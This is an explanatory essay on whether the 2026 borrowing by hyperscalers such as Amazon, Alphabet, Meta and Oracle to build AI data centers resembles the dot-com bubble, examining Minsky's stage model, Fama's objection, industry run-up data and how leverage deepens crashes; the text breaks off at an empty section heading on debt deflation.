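# Comparing the AI data center debt boom of 2026 with the dot-com bubble

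## Borrowing for AI data centers in July 2026 and the bubble argument

In the AI data center debt boom, a small group of technology companies has borrowed heavily to pay for the buildings, chips and power equipment behind artificial intelligence. The borrowing picked up in 2025 and ran at about twice that pace or more in 2026. These companies had long paid for new equipment mostly out of their own earnings, so when they began selling tens of billions of dollars in bonds, investors asked whether this was a bubble. A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what the assets' likely earnings can justify, followed by a collapse. The usual comparison was with the dot-com boom, when technology shares soared in the late 1990s and then fell from 2000 to 2002. Two groups of companies failed in that crash: internet businesses that had relied mainly on shareholders' money, and telecom companies that had borrowed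 to lay fiber-optic cable.

It is uncertain whether AI is in a bubble and, if it is, whether the borrowing will make its end worse. In the second week of July 2026, three pieces of news about the borrowing came out within four days. On July 11, Reuben Gregg Brewer, who writes for the investment-advice publisher The Motley Fool, argued that heavy debt makes a harsh ending more likely, in an article republished by the stock exchange company Nasdaq. His argument is common and simple enough to examine step by step, once a few financial terms are defined.

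### Why profitable companies borrow

Most of the borrowers are hyperscalers, very large cloud computing companies that own warehouses full of servers, use some of the computing power themselves and rent out the rest. The five most relevant here are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In July, Techstrong IT put the hyperscalers' pledged spending for 2026 at up to $725 billion, to be funded by cash, new debt and arrangements that do not count as debt on a balance sheet.

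Capital spending is money that goes into long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Meta (2026) reported $31.08 billion of it for April to June. The cash leaves at once, but the cost reduces profit gradually, as the equipment wears out. Alphabet paid $80.6 billion for property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but deducted only $13.6 billion of depreciation from its profit, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). A company can therefore report high profits and run short of spare cash in the same quarter.

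Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. From April to June, Meta's operations brought in $31.86 billion and its capital spending was $31.08 billion, which left $784 million. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that Meta also sold $24.9 billion of long-term debt in those three months and bought back no stock, after buying back more than $10 billion a year earlier. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described a deliberate move toward "a greater mix of debt" for projects with long lives. By Fortune's calculation, Meta's forecast meant capital spending of between $39 billion and $47 billion in each of the two remaining quarters, while its operations were bringing in only about $32 billion a quarter, so April to June was probably Meta's last quarter of 2026 with positive free cash flow.

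Free cash flow depends a good deal on the period measured, and Amazon's figures need particular care. Several reports in July noted that its free cash flow had turned negative in the March quarter, and the figures in Amazon's *AMZN Q1 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) do work out at about minus $17 billion. But the March quarter was also negative in 2025, by about $7 billion. The twelve-month figure is a better sign of strain. It fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though cash from operations rose 30% to $148.5 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*, recounts how Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, explained the gap to analysts in April. The cloud business pays for land, power, buildings and chips between six months and two years before it can earn anything from them, so the faster it grows, the more cash it needs up front.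 For a while, then, free cash flow would not distinguish a builder with good customers from one with none.

The gap widened after July. In late August, S&P Global Ratings forecast negative free cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027 (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). S&P's six are the usual five and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought the AI developer xAI. In the September quarter, Amazon took in $42.4 billion from operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, while Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026).

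A company in that position can run down its savings, sell new shares or borrow. Large companies borrow mostly by selling bonds, which are loans split into tradable pieces. The buyer hands over the money, collects interest on fixed dates and gets the principal back when the bond matures. Amazon's July sale came in eight parts, with terms of three to 40 years. Alphabet has a 6.125% bond that matures in 2126. A bond's yield, the return a buyer gets at today's price, changes every day as investors trade. When holders want to sell, the price drops and the yield rises, and the company will have to offer close to that higher yield the next time it borrows.

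The credit spread is the part of a bond's yield that reflects doubts about the borrower, measured as the extra interest over a safe government bond of the same length. In July, the spread on Amazon's 40-year bonds was about 1.25 percentage points over US Treasuries, or 125 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Credit ratings are the other common gauge. Agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. On S&P's scale, BBB- or better is investment grade, and anything lower is "high yield" or "junk". Many pension funds and insurers have rules that bar them from owning junk bonds or limit how many they can own, so a company that drops below investment grade loses a large group of lenders just when it looks weakest. In July 2026 Oracle reached the lowest investment-grade rating.

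### Three pieces of news

On Tuesday, July 7, Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds, a sale that Bank of America's analysts called a surprise. Accounts of investor demand differ widely. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that demand "ran hot", while Bank of America wrote that "investors are pushing back". Some reports put orders at 2.5 times the bonds on offer, and others at 1.6 times.

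Both ratios are correct, but they describe orders at different times on the same day. In a bond sale like this, the banks propose a generous spread and investors place orders. If there are enough orders, the banks trim the spread, and some investors may drop out. Orders for Amazon's bonds peaked at $62 billion, or 2.5 times the size of the sale. After the banks cut the spread on the longest bonds by about 20 basis points, orders fell to about $41 billion, or 1.6 times. The peak ratio is the fair one to compare with Amazon's previous dollar sale, in March, which was larger, at $37 billion, and drew peak orders of 3.2 times that amount. The average for high-grade US bonds in 2026 had been about four times, according to TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

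Demand was weaker, though far from absent. Bank of America judged it the weakest reception for any hyperscaler since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025. Amazon had to pay 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest bonds, presumably measured against its existing bonds, as is usual for such concessions. An extra 20 basis points costs $2 million a year on each billion dollars borrowed, which is negligible for Amazon. More notably, spreads on hyperscaler bonds widened by six to 15 basis points that day, Gerut reports, and Bank of America thought the sale had even helped push up the yield on ten-year Treasuries.

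Investors were probably objecting to the quantity of debt more than to Amazon. In June, Nvidia and SpaceX had each sold $25 billion of bonds, and SpaceX's lost value so quickly that some traders were stunned. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July investors were selling older technology bonds, including Amazon's, to make room for new ones. A fund that limits its holdings in one company or industry does this once it reaches its limit, whatever it thinks of the borrower. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that across hyperscaler bond sales, orders had fallen from nearly $5 per dollar of bonds in February to less than $2 in July. In a note that Fortune (2026) quoted on July 17, he concluded that investors might want wider spreads before they bought more.

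Bank of America did not think the pushback was very significant yet, and Amazon had by then finished its dollar borrowing for the year, according to unnamed people cited by Bloomberg. But a saturated bond market is a problem for companies that must keep borrowing, and the same July 17 report in Fortune (2026) gave a forecast that the top five hyperscalers would sell $300 billion of bonds a year over the coming years, up from $175 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure already looked low, since Bank of America had counted $194 billion from hyperscalers by July 8.

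S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on July 9, citing the scale of its AI building. The outlook was stable, meaning S&P did not expect to cut again soon (PPC Land, 2026). Oracle is by far the weakest of the five, with free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May, by its own figures. Bond investors were already treating Oracle as riskier than its new rating implied. Its ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5%, closer to typical junk-bond yields than to the average for its new grade, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

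A rating can also matter outside the bond market. Weeks before the cut, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators in one power company's territory, Milwaukee NNS reports.

Amazon's sale and Oracle's downgrade make it hard to speak of "hyperscaler debt" as one thing. Investors asked Amazon for a slightly better price, but they already doubted Oracle's credit, for reasons particular to that company.

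### What the $350 billion counts

The last of the three items came on Friday, July 10, when Bloomberg published a figure of $350 billion for the five hyperscalers' debt. People have since quoted it both as the total the five companies owed and as the amount they had added in about five years. Dina's article does both, giving the figure as a total in the headline but saying in the text that the companies had "piled on" the money. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Down on AI Infrastructure* and Techstrong IT both describe an addition, which Techstrong IT dates from 2019. Judging by the web link in Dina's article, Bloomberg's own headline had the debt load doubling to $350 billion, which would make the figure a total.

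The companies' accounts are enough to settle the most important part of the bubble argument. The figure for Oracle comes from a Reuters analysis on the site of the exchange operator Euronext (2026).

| Company | Date of the figure in 2026 | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | May 31 | $129.5 billion |
| Amazon | March 31 | $119.1 billion |
| Alphabet | June 30 | $98.2 billion |
| Meta | June 30 | $83.7 billion |
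| Four companies together | | about $430 billion |

The table omits Microsoft, and its figure for Amazon predates the July sale, but the sum is still well over $350 billion. So Bloomberg's count did not include everything the five companies owed in July 2026.

Bloomberg's count of $350 billion may be what the five companies owed at the end of 2025. Amazon's long-term debt was then $65.6 billion and Alphabet's was $46.5 billion, and the two had added $105 billion by the dates in the table. Subtracting that increase and the $24.9 billion that Meta borrowed in the spring brings the total for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to about $300 billion, so Microsoft would have to owe about $50 billion for the five to reach $350 billion. This estimate is rough because it uses Oracle's debt from May, but a total of $350 billion at the end of 2025 is quite possible. The interest bill reported with Bloomberg's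 count, about $10 billion for the five, was also for 2025.

The other reading, that the companies doubled their debt by adding $350 billion, works only with a wider definition of debt. It implies that they ended up owing about $700 billion, which is more than their bonds and loans add up to. Leases might fill the gap. Amazon alone had $90.8 billion of long-term lease liabilities in March, on top of the debt in the table, and both PYMNTS and Techstrong IT use the phrase "debt obligations", which could include leases. For July 2026, it is therefore defensible to say that the companies added $350 billion, but wrong to call that their total debt. Alphabet's long-term debt more than doubled in six months, and that speed is more striking than either reading.

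Other figures circulating that month measure debt sold over a period, not what companies owe on a given day. Bank of America counted $270 billion of AI-related bonds sold in 2026 by July 8, against $136 billion in all of 2025. Bloomberg counted $335 billion of AI-linked debt of all kinds worldwide. At the end of the month, S&P put the total at $225 billion for hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). Each firm uses its own definition of AI, and none subtracts the old debt that companies repaid in the meantime. Adding these figures to the $350 billion, or comparing them with one another to show a trend, would therefore be misleading.

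### Brewer's argument

Brewer published on the Saturday of that week, July 11. Set out in steps, his case runs like this:

1. Bubbles pass through five stages. The usual list, which goes back to the economist Hyman Minsky, is displacement (something new arrives), boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic.
2. AI is late in the euphoria stage, with bouts of profit-taking already under way.
3. A bubble does not need debt, but debt exaggerates it.
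4. The dot-com crash shows what the result looks like.
5. Companies are borrowing heavily for AI, so the risk of a harsh fall is higher.

Brewer's conclusion is more cautious than the word "bubble" suggests. He claims that if AI shares fall, the debt will probably make them fall harder, but he does not predict a crash or say when a fall might come. The concern is sensible, but the claim is hard to disprove. Another two years of rising prices would be compatible with it, and someone could always attribute a mild fall to luck.

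Most of his evidence shows that AI companies are borrowing a great deal. He cites bond sales by Meta, SpaceX, Amazon and Nvidia, which nobody disputes. He also cites Meta's plan to lease out computing capacity it does not need, which could be a sign of overbuilding or just a new line of business. He asserts without support that bubbles have five stages and that debt exaggerates them. Much of his argument therefore rests on the history of the dot-com crash alone.

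The second step has a problem that more evidence of borrowing would not solve. The stage model describes how bubbles unfold, so placing AI in the euphoria stage assumes that AI is a bubble. A sound industry that is growing rapidly also has soaring shares, excited investors and days when some of them sell. Profit-taking is an especially weak sign because it happens in every rising market. By mid-July, according to Techstrong IT, shares in Microsoft and Oracle had dropped more than 20% for the year, and only Alphabet among the five had beaten the S&P 500 index. This could be euphoria giving way to profit-taking, but it could equally be investors sensibly marking the companies down because of their costs, which people in a euphoria generally don't do.

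If debt made the dot-com crash worse, the damage should have been greatest among the large borrowers, which were the telecom companies. The internet companies that "dot-com" usually brings to mind had raised their money mainly from shareholders and venture capital funds. The precedent therefore supports an argument about AI data center debt only if today's borrowers resemble the telecom companies in the ways that mattered to the crash.

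Brewer lists bond sales but doesn't compare them with the balance sheets of the companies that made them, and without that comparison "heavy" has no meaning. Analysts measure leverage, the use of borrowed money, by comparing a company's debt with its earnings, assets or shareholders' equity. Amazon's $25 billion sale equals about two months of the cash from its operations. In the March quarter, the company earned more interest on its savings ($1.1 billion) than it was charged on its debt ($0.8 billion). The same sale would be a much larger burden for Oracle, whose operations brought in $32 billion in a whole year. Two of Brewer's four examples, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not among the five hyperscalers. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are building data centers, and its bond sale in June was its first in five years. SpaceX sold its bonds only days after an initial share offering that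 had raised $86 billion, more than three times as much as the bond sale.

Debt was only part of the outside money that went into AI in 2026. In the first half of the year, Alphabet raised $56.2 billion by borrowing and nearly $50 billion from new common and preferred stock. It also stopped buying back shares, on which it had spent $28.3 billion a year before. Unlike lenders, ordinary shareholders who lose money cannot push a company into default. A company that sells stock while it borrows is adding to the equity that protects its lenders. To show that the boom is becoming more fragile, one would have to show, company by company, that debt is growing faster than equity.

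None of this refutes Brewer. His claim about debt could be right for the weaker borrowers and wrong for the stronger ones, and over the rest of 2026 spending moved further ahead of cash, as he had feared. Others who knew the companies' credit better were also uneasy. Jason Pompeii, who analyzes corporate debt at Fitch, told Bloomberg that the surge rested on "demand hype that is very aspirational at this point". Gil Luria of the brokerage DA Davidson thought the businesses were changing abruptly from software companies with little equipment to owners of heavy equipment. Bloomberg's cautionary example was Intel, which borrowed to expand, failed to produce competitive AI chips, lost money for years and needed a US government bailout. Intel's case shows that a company that borrows heavily can get into serious trouble through its own mistakes, without a market-wide panic.

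The borrowing companies' executives disagreed. In his April letter to shareholders, which PYMNTS quotes, Jassy addressed whether AI was over-hyped, whether it was a bubble and whether the returns would be appealing. His answers, at least for Amazon, were "no, no, and yes". He pointed to customers' commitments to Amazon's cloud business, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that demand for computing still exceeded supply. Both claims can be checked, but they come from executives who had already committed the money.

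Brewer's publisher, The Motley Fool, also has an interest, though a less obvious one. It sells stock-picking advice and holds some of the shares its writers discuss. This doesn't determine which way an article will lean, since alarm and reassurance both attract readers who want to know what to do with their savings, and the publisher ran articles of both kinds within a week. Around July 16 it published *Is the AI Infrastructure Build-Out a Bubble?*, which Nasdaq also carried. That article starts from the same figure, more than $700 billion of spending in 2026 by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and acknowledges some similarities to earlier bubbles but finds more differences. It recommends the hyperscalers as perhaps the best way to invest in AI, for defensive reasons as well as for growth. It presents them as the companies most likely to survive a crash, while Brewer had warned that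 their borrowing could make one worse.

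## The five stages of a bubble

Brewer starts from the claim that bubbles pass through five stages. This idea has a respectable origin in economic history, but the popular list of stages differs from the original in ways that matter for his argument about debt. Both versions also depend on people being able to recognize a bubble, which is harder than it sounds.

### What counts as a bubble

In everyday use, a bubble is a pattern in prices. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger, whose *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978) made the stage model famous, defined it in the book's 2000 edition as "an upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes". Anyone with a price chart can apply that definition, but only after prices collapse. Robert Shiller, in *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), defines a bubble by how it spreads: rising prices excite investors, and the excitement passes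 from person to person by "psychological contagion". Someone deciding whether to buy, though, mainly needs to know whether likely earnings justify the price, which is the economist's usual test.

An 1845 investors' pamphlet, quoted in Campbell's *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (2010), shows how to calculate a justified share price. If money earns 4% elsewhere, a £100 railway share that pays a 6% dividend is worth £150, because £6 is 4% of £150. If the railway pays 10%, the share is worth £250. The calculation depends on future dividends, which nobody knows. If the 6% dividend later drops to 3%, the share is worth only £75, half what a buyer paid at £150. If the dividend stays at 6% and interest rates fall to 3%, the share is worth £200, which is £50 more than the buyer paid.

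A bubble is hard to prove while it is happening because anyone who calls a price too high is relying on a forecast of earnings and interest rates, and someone with a more hopeful forecast can reply that the price is fine. Even decades later, a researcher who finds a gap between price and value may have got the value wrong.

### From Minsky's model to the popular list

Hyman Minsky was an American monetary economist who thought the financial system was fragile by nature. Kindleberger used Minsky's model to organize several centuries of crises, and mixed in older terms from Adam Smith's time. His account shares displacement, boom and euphoria with the popular five-stage list, but then goes through distress and revulsion before panic. He gives profit-taking one sentence, about a few insiders who sell near the top. British railway shares in the 1840s, a standard example, show how much difference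 the labels make.

A displacement is an outside event that changes where people expect to make profits. Businesses and investors move their money toward the new opportunity, and lenders back them. Low interest rates are a better candidate for the displacement here than the railway itself, because the first modern passenger line, between Liverpool and Manchester, had opened in 1830, 13 years before share prices took off. In 1844, British government bonds paying 3% traded at face value for the first time in over a century, so savers had reason to look for higher returns elsewhere. Railways had also cut their fares. Kindleberger's definition covers inventions, wars, harvests and falls in interest rates, so a historian can nearly always find a displacement afterwards.

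During the boom, buyers mostly want the income from the business, companies expand to meet demand, and banks lend more. Between 1843 and 1846, passenger receipts at Britain's ten largest railways rose 41% and goods receipts rose 42%, with only 25% more track. Dividends were rising too, so the buying, expansion and lending do not look irrational.

Euphoria begins when people buy mainly to resell at a higher price. Newcomers join because they have seen others get rich, sellers offer them increasingly doubtful assets, and lenders ask for little money down. By the autumn of 1845, according to some estimates, promoters had proposed over a thousand new railways, of which they built only a small number. Campbell's index of established railway shares began 1843 at 1,000 and reached its highest point, 1,718, in early August 1845. Investors could pay for shares in installments, which let them sign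 up for more than they could afford. According to the history website *Railway Mania*, however, most of the capital came from experienced investors, often with local knowledge, rather than from newcomers.

In the profit-taking stage, insiders sell to newcomers and prices level off. Kindleberger was more interested in the distress that may follow, when investors begin to realize that a rush for cash could leave borrowers unable to repay. The railway case fits distress better than profit-taking because shareholders sold to raise cash, whether or not they had made a profit. By early October 1845, according to the investment firm Winton (2018), they were selling because the railway companies had called in the next installments.

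In a panic, holders rush to sell before everyone else does. Lenders refuse to accept the asset as security for loans, which is part of what Kindleberger meant by revulsion. The panic stops when prices get low enough to tempt buyers back, when the exchange halts trading, or when a central bank convinces people there will be enough cash. In October 1845, as news of the Irish potato blight spread, the Bank of England raised interest rates by half a percentage point. Shares in the Great Western, Britain's largest railway, fell 40%.

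The popular list ends with the panic, but about two-thirds of the total fall in Campbell's index came later. The index was down 18.5% from its peak by the end of November 1845. It held steady through 1846, began a long decline in January 1847 and finished 1850 at 727. Someone who bought at the end of November 1845, after the panic had passed, would have lost nearly half the investment by the end of 1850, before counting dividends. Kindleberger's order doesn't fit perfectly either, since distress among banks and merchants was at its worst in 1847, after the 1845 panic.

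Historians still disagree about whether this was a bubble. Campbell thinks it was not, at least in the economist's sense. Average railway dividends rose to 7.2% of the money shareholders had paid in, then fell 60% to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Share prices, which had peaked earlier, fell 58%. Campbell also compared railway shares with those of large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. When Campbell allowed for current dividends and risk, railway shares looked significantly overpriced in 31 to 110 of those weeks, depending on the equation. Campbell found no such weeks after also allowing for later dividend growth.

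But buyers in 1845 did not know the later dividends. Campbell also left out the new lines that had not yet opened, where one would expect the wildest speculation. Odlyzko (2010) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, arguing that reliable figures available at the time showed that demand for the railways would be too low. The disagreement is over whether investors could have foreseen the fall in dividends. It was still unresolved after more than 160 years, even with all the prices and dividends on record.

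### Whether a bubble needs debt

In Minsky's model, credit feeds the boom from the start, whereas Brewer treats debt as optional. Banks lend more, which gives people more money to spend and pushes up prices. Minsky particularly emphasized people who borrowed to buy assets they meant to resell. Kindleberger added new banks, new kinds of loans and lending between individuals as sources of credit. In a later edition of the book, Kindleberger (2008) says businesses and individuals borrow as soon as the displacement raises their hopes of profit.

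The popular list leaves out distress and revulsion, the two stages in which debt causes harm. Distress is largely a fear that borrowers will fail to repay, and in revulsion lenders stop making new loans. Without these stages, a reader could easily conclude that debt is not essential to a bubble.

Still, Brewer's looser version fits more episodes. Kindleberger set out to explain financial crises and chose cases that involved an expansion of money and credit, so the book cannot show that prices soar and collapse only when there is one. Even Kindleberger's account of "overtrading", the excess that often follows euphoria, doesn't always require debt. People may overtrade by borrowing too much, overestimating profits or buying purely to resell. The internet companies of the late 1990s, for example, boomed with little corporate borrowing.

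Even without much borrowing, prices can go through a boom, euphoria and a collapse, with shareholders bearing most of the loss. Minsky's original model is more useful for explaining how a fall in one asset's price causes trouble for banks and for borrowers who never owned it. It therefore supports Brewer's worry about debt better than the five-stage list he used.

Borrowing can also be easy to miss. Kindleberger counts buying in installments as borrowing, because the buyer still owes money on an asset whose price may fall. In that sense, the railway shareholders of 1845 were in debt even if their companies had no loans.

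### Fama's objection

The stages are easy to assign after a crash, but the model does not specify how long each one lasts or at what price the next begins. Kindleberger described the book as "financial history, not economic forecasting". He judged that bank lending to developing countries was in distress by 1978, but the world did not recognize it until Mexico's debt crisis of August 1982.

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen, has a more basic objection. He is known for the theory that market prices reflect the information available to investors. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" and argued that there was no reliable evidence that anyone could predict such declines. When he and his colleagues used dividends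 and interest rates to forecast US stock returns, they never found a statistically reliable forecast of a loss. If nobody can show in advance that a price will fall, calling it a bubble adds nothing to the fact that it later fell. In 2010 Fama had said that "most bubbles are twenty-twenty hindsight", as quoted in Fight Finance's teaching handout *Asset Bubbles*.

Some economists have called bubbles in advance. LSE's *Q and A with Robert McCauley on Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2023) gives several examples, including Shiller's warnings in the late 1990s and mid-2000s and Kindleberger's 1978 warning about international lending. Fama argued in WNIN's *What's a Bubble?* (2013) that after each crash reporters find somebody who predicted it, and "that person gets anointed" without anyone checking their earlier predictions. He said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles.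 That is an unreasonable test for one career, but the complaint about selective memory is fair. Even a correct warning can be useless for timing. US stock prices doubled after Shiller pointed out in December 1996 that they were high, and fell only much later.

However, *Fama on bubbles* (Engsted, 2014) points out that Fama's objection applies only to irrational bubbles. In a rational bubble, investors may know that a price is inflated and still hold the asset, because the likely gains make up for the risk of collapse. Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year, and the inflated part of the price has a one-in-five chance of vanishing each year. In each year that it survives, it must grow by 37.5%, because 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1. The average return is then 10% a year, and a collapse is almost certain eventually, but nobody can tell when. So bubbles could exist even if Fama is right that nobody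 can predict the falls.

### Forty industry booms

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tests Fama's challenge without relying on hindsight. The three Harvard economists looked for every US industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012. They counted a crash whenever an industry's shares fell at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

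Of the 40 run-ups, 21 crashed. Across all industries and dates, the chance of a crash within two years was 14%, so a crash was nearly four times as likely after a run-up of this size. Larger run-ups crashed more often. When the researchers raised the threshold from 100% to 150%, 12 of the 15 run-ups that qualified crashed. In other countries, they found that 53 of 107 run-ups crashed.

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. In the two years after each of the 40 US run-ups first met the criteria, industry returns averaged about zero, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, because gains in the industries that kept rising offset losses in those that crashed. Computer software met the criteria three times. It returned 128% in the two years after August 1978 and 42% in the two years after October 1992, but lost 36% in the two years after March 1999.

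Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether the run-ups that crashed looked different from the rest at the start. The table gives the averages for some of the features they tested.

| Feature when the run-up first met the criteria | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over two years | 172% | 141% |
| Part of that gain made in the second year | 123 points | 91 points |
| One-year change in the industry's volatility rank | up 9 percentiles | down 3 percentiles |
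| Companies that had issued new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Price of the whole stock market relative to its long-run earnings | 25 | 19 |
| Industry's trading-volume rank | 67th percentile | 70th percentile |
| Sales growth | 29% | 23% |

Run-ups that ended badly tended to accelerate, with prices swinging more from day to day and more companies selling new stock. The youngest companies also outperformed older ones. Several of these features resemble euphoria, so that stage seems to leave measurable traces. Trading volume was high in both groups, so it didn't distinguish them, even though people often take heavy trading as a sign of a bubble. Fast-growing sales, a sign of real demand, were no protection either. Sales grew faster in the run-ups that ended badly, though the difference in the table is too small to be statistically reliable.

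These findings are tentative. The researchers tested 11 features on only 40 cases, so some were likely to look useful by chance. Six passed a correction meant to limit false findings to about one in ten, and only acceleration passed the strictest correction. The cases also overlap. Five of the 21 crashes followed run-ups identified in 1999 and 2000, and four followed run-ups from 1928 and 1929, so the 21 crashes represent perhaps eight separate episodes.

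The label "euphoria" is less informative for an investor than these odds, though it can prompt useful checks, such as whether new buyers are relying on resale and who will have to find cash if prices stop rising. After a very large run-up, roughly even odds of losing 40% from a peak within two years are a good reason not to hold more of an industry than one can afford to see fall. But a stage label doesn't predict when a crash will come. In the run-ups that crashed, prices rose by another 30% on average before they peaked, about six months after the run-up first met the criteria. Computer hardware met them in March 1999 and more than doubled again over the next 17 months, so investors who correctly saw a bubble and bet against the industry could have gone broke before the crash.

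Greenwood and colleagues tested whether companies were issuing shares, but not whether those companies or their investors were borrowing. Their 40 cases therefore provide no evidence on whether debt makes a crash more likely or more severe.

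## How borrowing can make a bubble worse

Brewer's claim that debt exaggerates a bubble could refer to any of three kinds of borrowing. Investors borrow to buy shares, companies borrow to build, and lenders such as banks borrow to lend. Most of the AI debt in the news in July 2026 came from companies borrowing to build. But the best-known account of how debt turns a fall in prices into a crash is about forced sales by investors and lenders.

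"Worse" is also ambiguous. Brewer meant that AI shares would fall harder, but economists who study debt and bubbles usually measure other effects, such as whether banks get into trouble or how much output a country loses afterwards.

### Investors who borrow to buy shares

Suppose an investor owns shares worth $100 and owes $80 on them. The investor's equity, the amount left after repaying the loan, is $20, so assets are five times equity. If the shares fall 10% to $90, equity halves to $10, and assets are now nine times equity. To get back to five times, the investor has to sell $40 of shares to repay half the loan. That leaves $50 of shares, $40 of debt and $10 of equity. An investor who owned the same shares without debt would also lose $10, but would not have to sell anything.

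To restore the old ratio of assets to equity, an investor must sell assets equal to the loss times the ratio minus one, here 10 × (5 − 1) = 40. If assets were only twice equity, the same loss would require a sale of 10. Investors don't always choose to restore the ratio, but a broker who has lent against shares usually limits it, and can sell the shares if the borrower exceeds the limit and does not add cash.

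Borrowing adds to a boom in the same way. If the shares rise 10% instead, to 110, the investor's equity grows to 30. At the old ratio of shares to equity, that supports 150 of shares, so the investor can borrow another 40 and buy more while prices are already rising.

A forced sale hurts other people only if it moves the price. If many investors sell at once and push the price down another 5%, the 50 of shares left in the example lose 2.5, and the investor must sell 10 more. If plenty of buyers have cash, the price may hardly move and the selling stops. *Leverage, Moral Hazard and Liquidity* models troubled financial firms selling assets to firms with more equity, so the effect on prices depends partly on how much debt the potential buyers have. *Leverage and Asset Bubbles* (Miller and Stiglitz, 2010) models a case in which heavily indebted owners sell to pay down debt and prices fall below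 where they would otherwise settle. These models explain how debt could make a crash deeper, but not how often it does.

A hyperscaler's bonds do not set off this kind of selling. Amazon, for example, doesn't have to repay a 40-year bond early if its shares drop. Brewer would need to know how much shareholders had borrowed to show that forced sales would make AI shares fall further, and his list of bond sales doesn't include that.

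### Companies that borrow to build

Borrowing looks attractive to a company when a project earns more than the interest rate, because it raises the owners' return. Suppose a project costs 100, and the owners put up 30 and borrow 70 at 6%, so they owe 4.2 a year in interest. If the project brings in 8 a year after running costs, the owners keep 3.8, a return of nearly 13% on their 30. Without debt they would earn 8%. Borrowing also lets them build more than three times as much with the same money. Their suppliers get more orders, which raises the suppliers' profits and probably their share prices. A company that borrows this way gets into trouble when its income is too low to pay its debts, rather than when its share price falls.

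If income drops to 3, the project falls 1.2 short of its interest payment. Its owners must cover the shortfall, persuade the lenders to wait, or default. A large company can use income from its other businesses, but a company that owns only this project probably can't. Without debt, the same project would earn only 3%, but its owners could keep it running for years.

A data center can keep running after its owner defaults. If the lenders seize the project and sell it for 50, the new owner earns 6% on the same income of 3 and can charge less than rivals who paid full price. This may push those rivals toward default too. New construction also stops when lenders withdraw, so suppliers lose orders. Companies without debt also cut back in a slump, but they can choose when to do so.

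Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorted borrowers by which payments their income could cover:

- A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal out of income. If the project's loan runs for 20 years in equal installments, it costs about 6.1 a year, which an income of 8 covers.
- A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not the principal. If the same loan is due in five years, equal installments would be about 16.6 a year. The project can pay its 4.2 of interest, but it needs a new loan to replace the old one.
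- A Ponzi borrower cannot even pay the interest. With an income of 3, the project has to borrow more or sell something to pay it. The name comes from the swindler Charles Ponzi, but the borrower need not be dishonest.

The same building with the same income can therefore be in either of the first two groups, depending on when the loan is due. Borrowers can also move from one group to the next without borrowing more. If the project's income fell to 5 and its owners had to replace the loan at 7.5%, interest would rise to 5.25 and they would become Ponzi borrowers. Minsky thought that long periods of prosperity moved an economy from mostly hedge borrowing toward the other two kinds. If the central bank then tightened credit to fight inflation, many borrowers would run short of cash at the same time and have to sell assets, and asset values would probably collapse.

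Minsky compared a company's debt payments with its cash from operations before subtracting capital spending, so negative free cash flow alone does not make a company a Ponzi borrower. A company can also cancel some of its capital spending. Amazon's free cash flow had almost vanished by March 2026, but its cash from operations still covered its interest many times over.

### Lenders that borrow to lend

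Banks and investment firms buy most of their assets with borrowed money, so the forced-sale example applies to them directly. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) used US data from 1963 to 2006 to compare how different groups respond when the value of their assets changes. Households mostly left their debt unchanged, so their ratio of assets to equity fell when house prices rose. Commercial banks tended to keep the ratio steady, so they borrowed more when their assets rose in value and sold assets or lent less when they fell. Securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, went further, raising the ratio when asset values rose and cutting it when they fell.

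Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008, had assets worth around 25 times its equity in November 2005. At that ratio, a 4% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the equity. After a 1% fall, the bank would have to sell nearly a quarter of its assets to get back to the old ratio.

In a boom, lenders' equity grows and they look for new borrowers, so investors and builders can borrow easily. When prices fall, lenders lend less to everyone, including businesses that had nothing to do with the bubble. Many lenders also rely on loans that they must renew every few days or weeks. This debt is cheap when prospects look good, so they take on a lot of it, and then cannot renew it after a shock.

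Adrian and Shin found much less of this behavior among ordinary companies. A hyperscaler is unlikely to sell data centers just because their market value has dropped 10%. The greater danger of forced selling comes from any investors who borrowed to buy AI bonds and loans.

### Fisher's debt deflation

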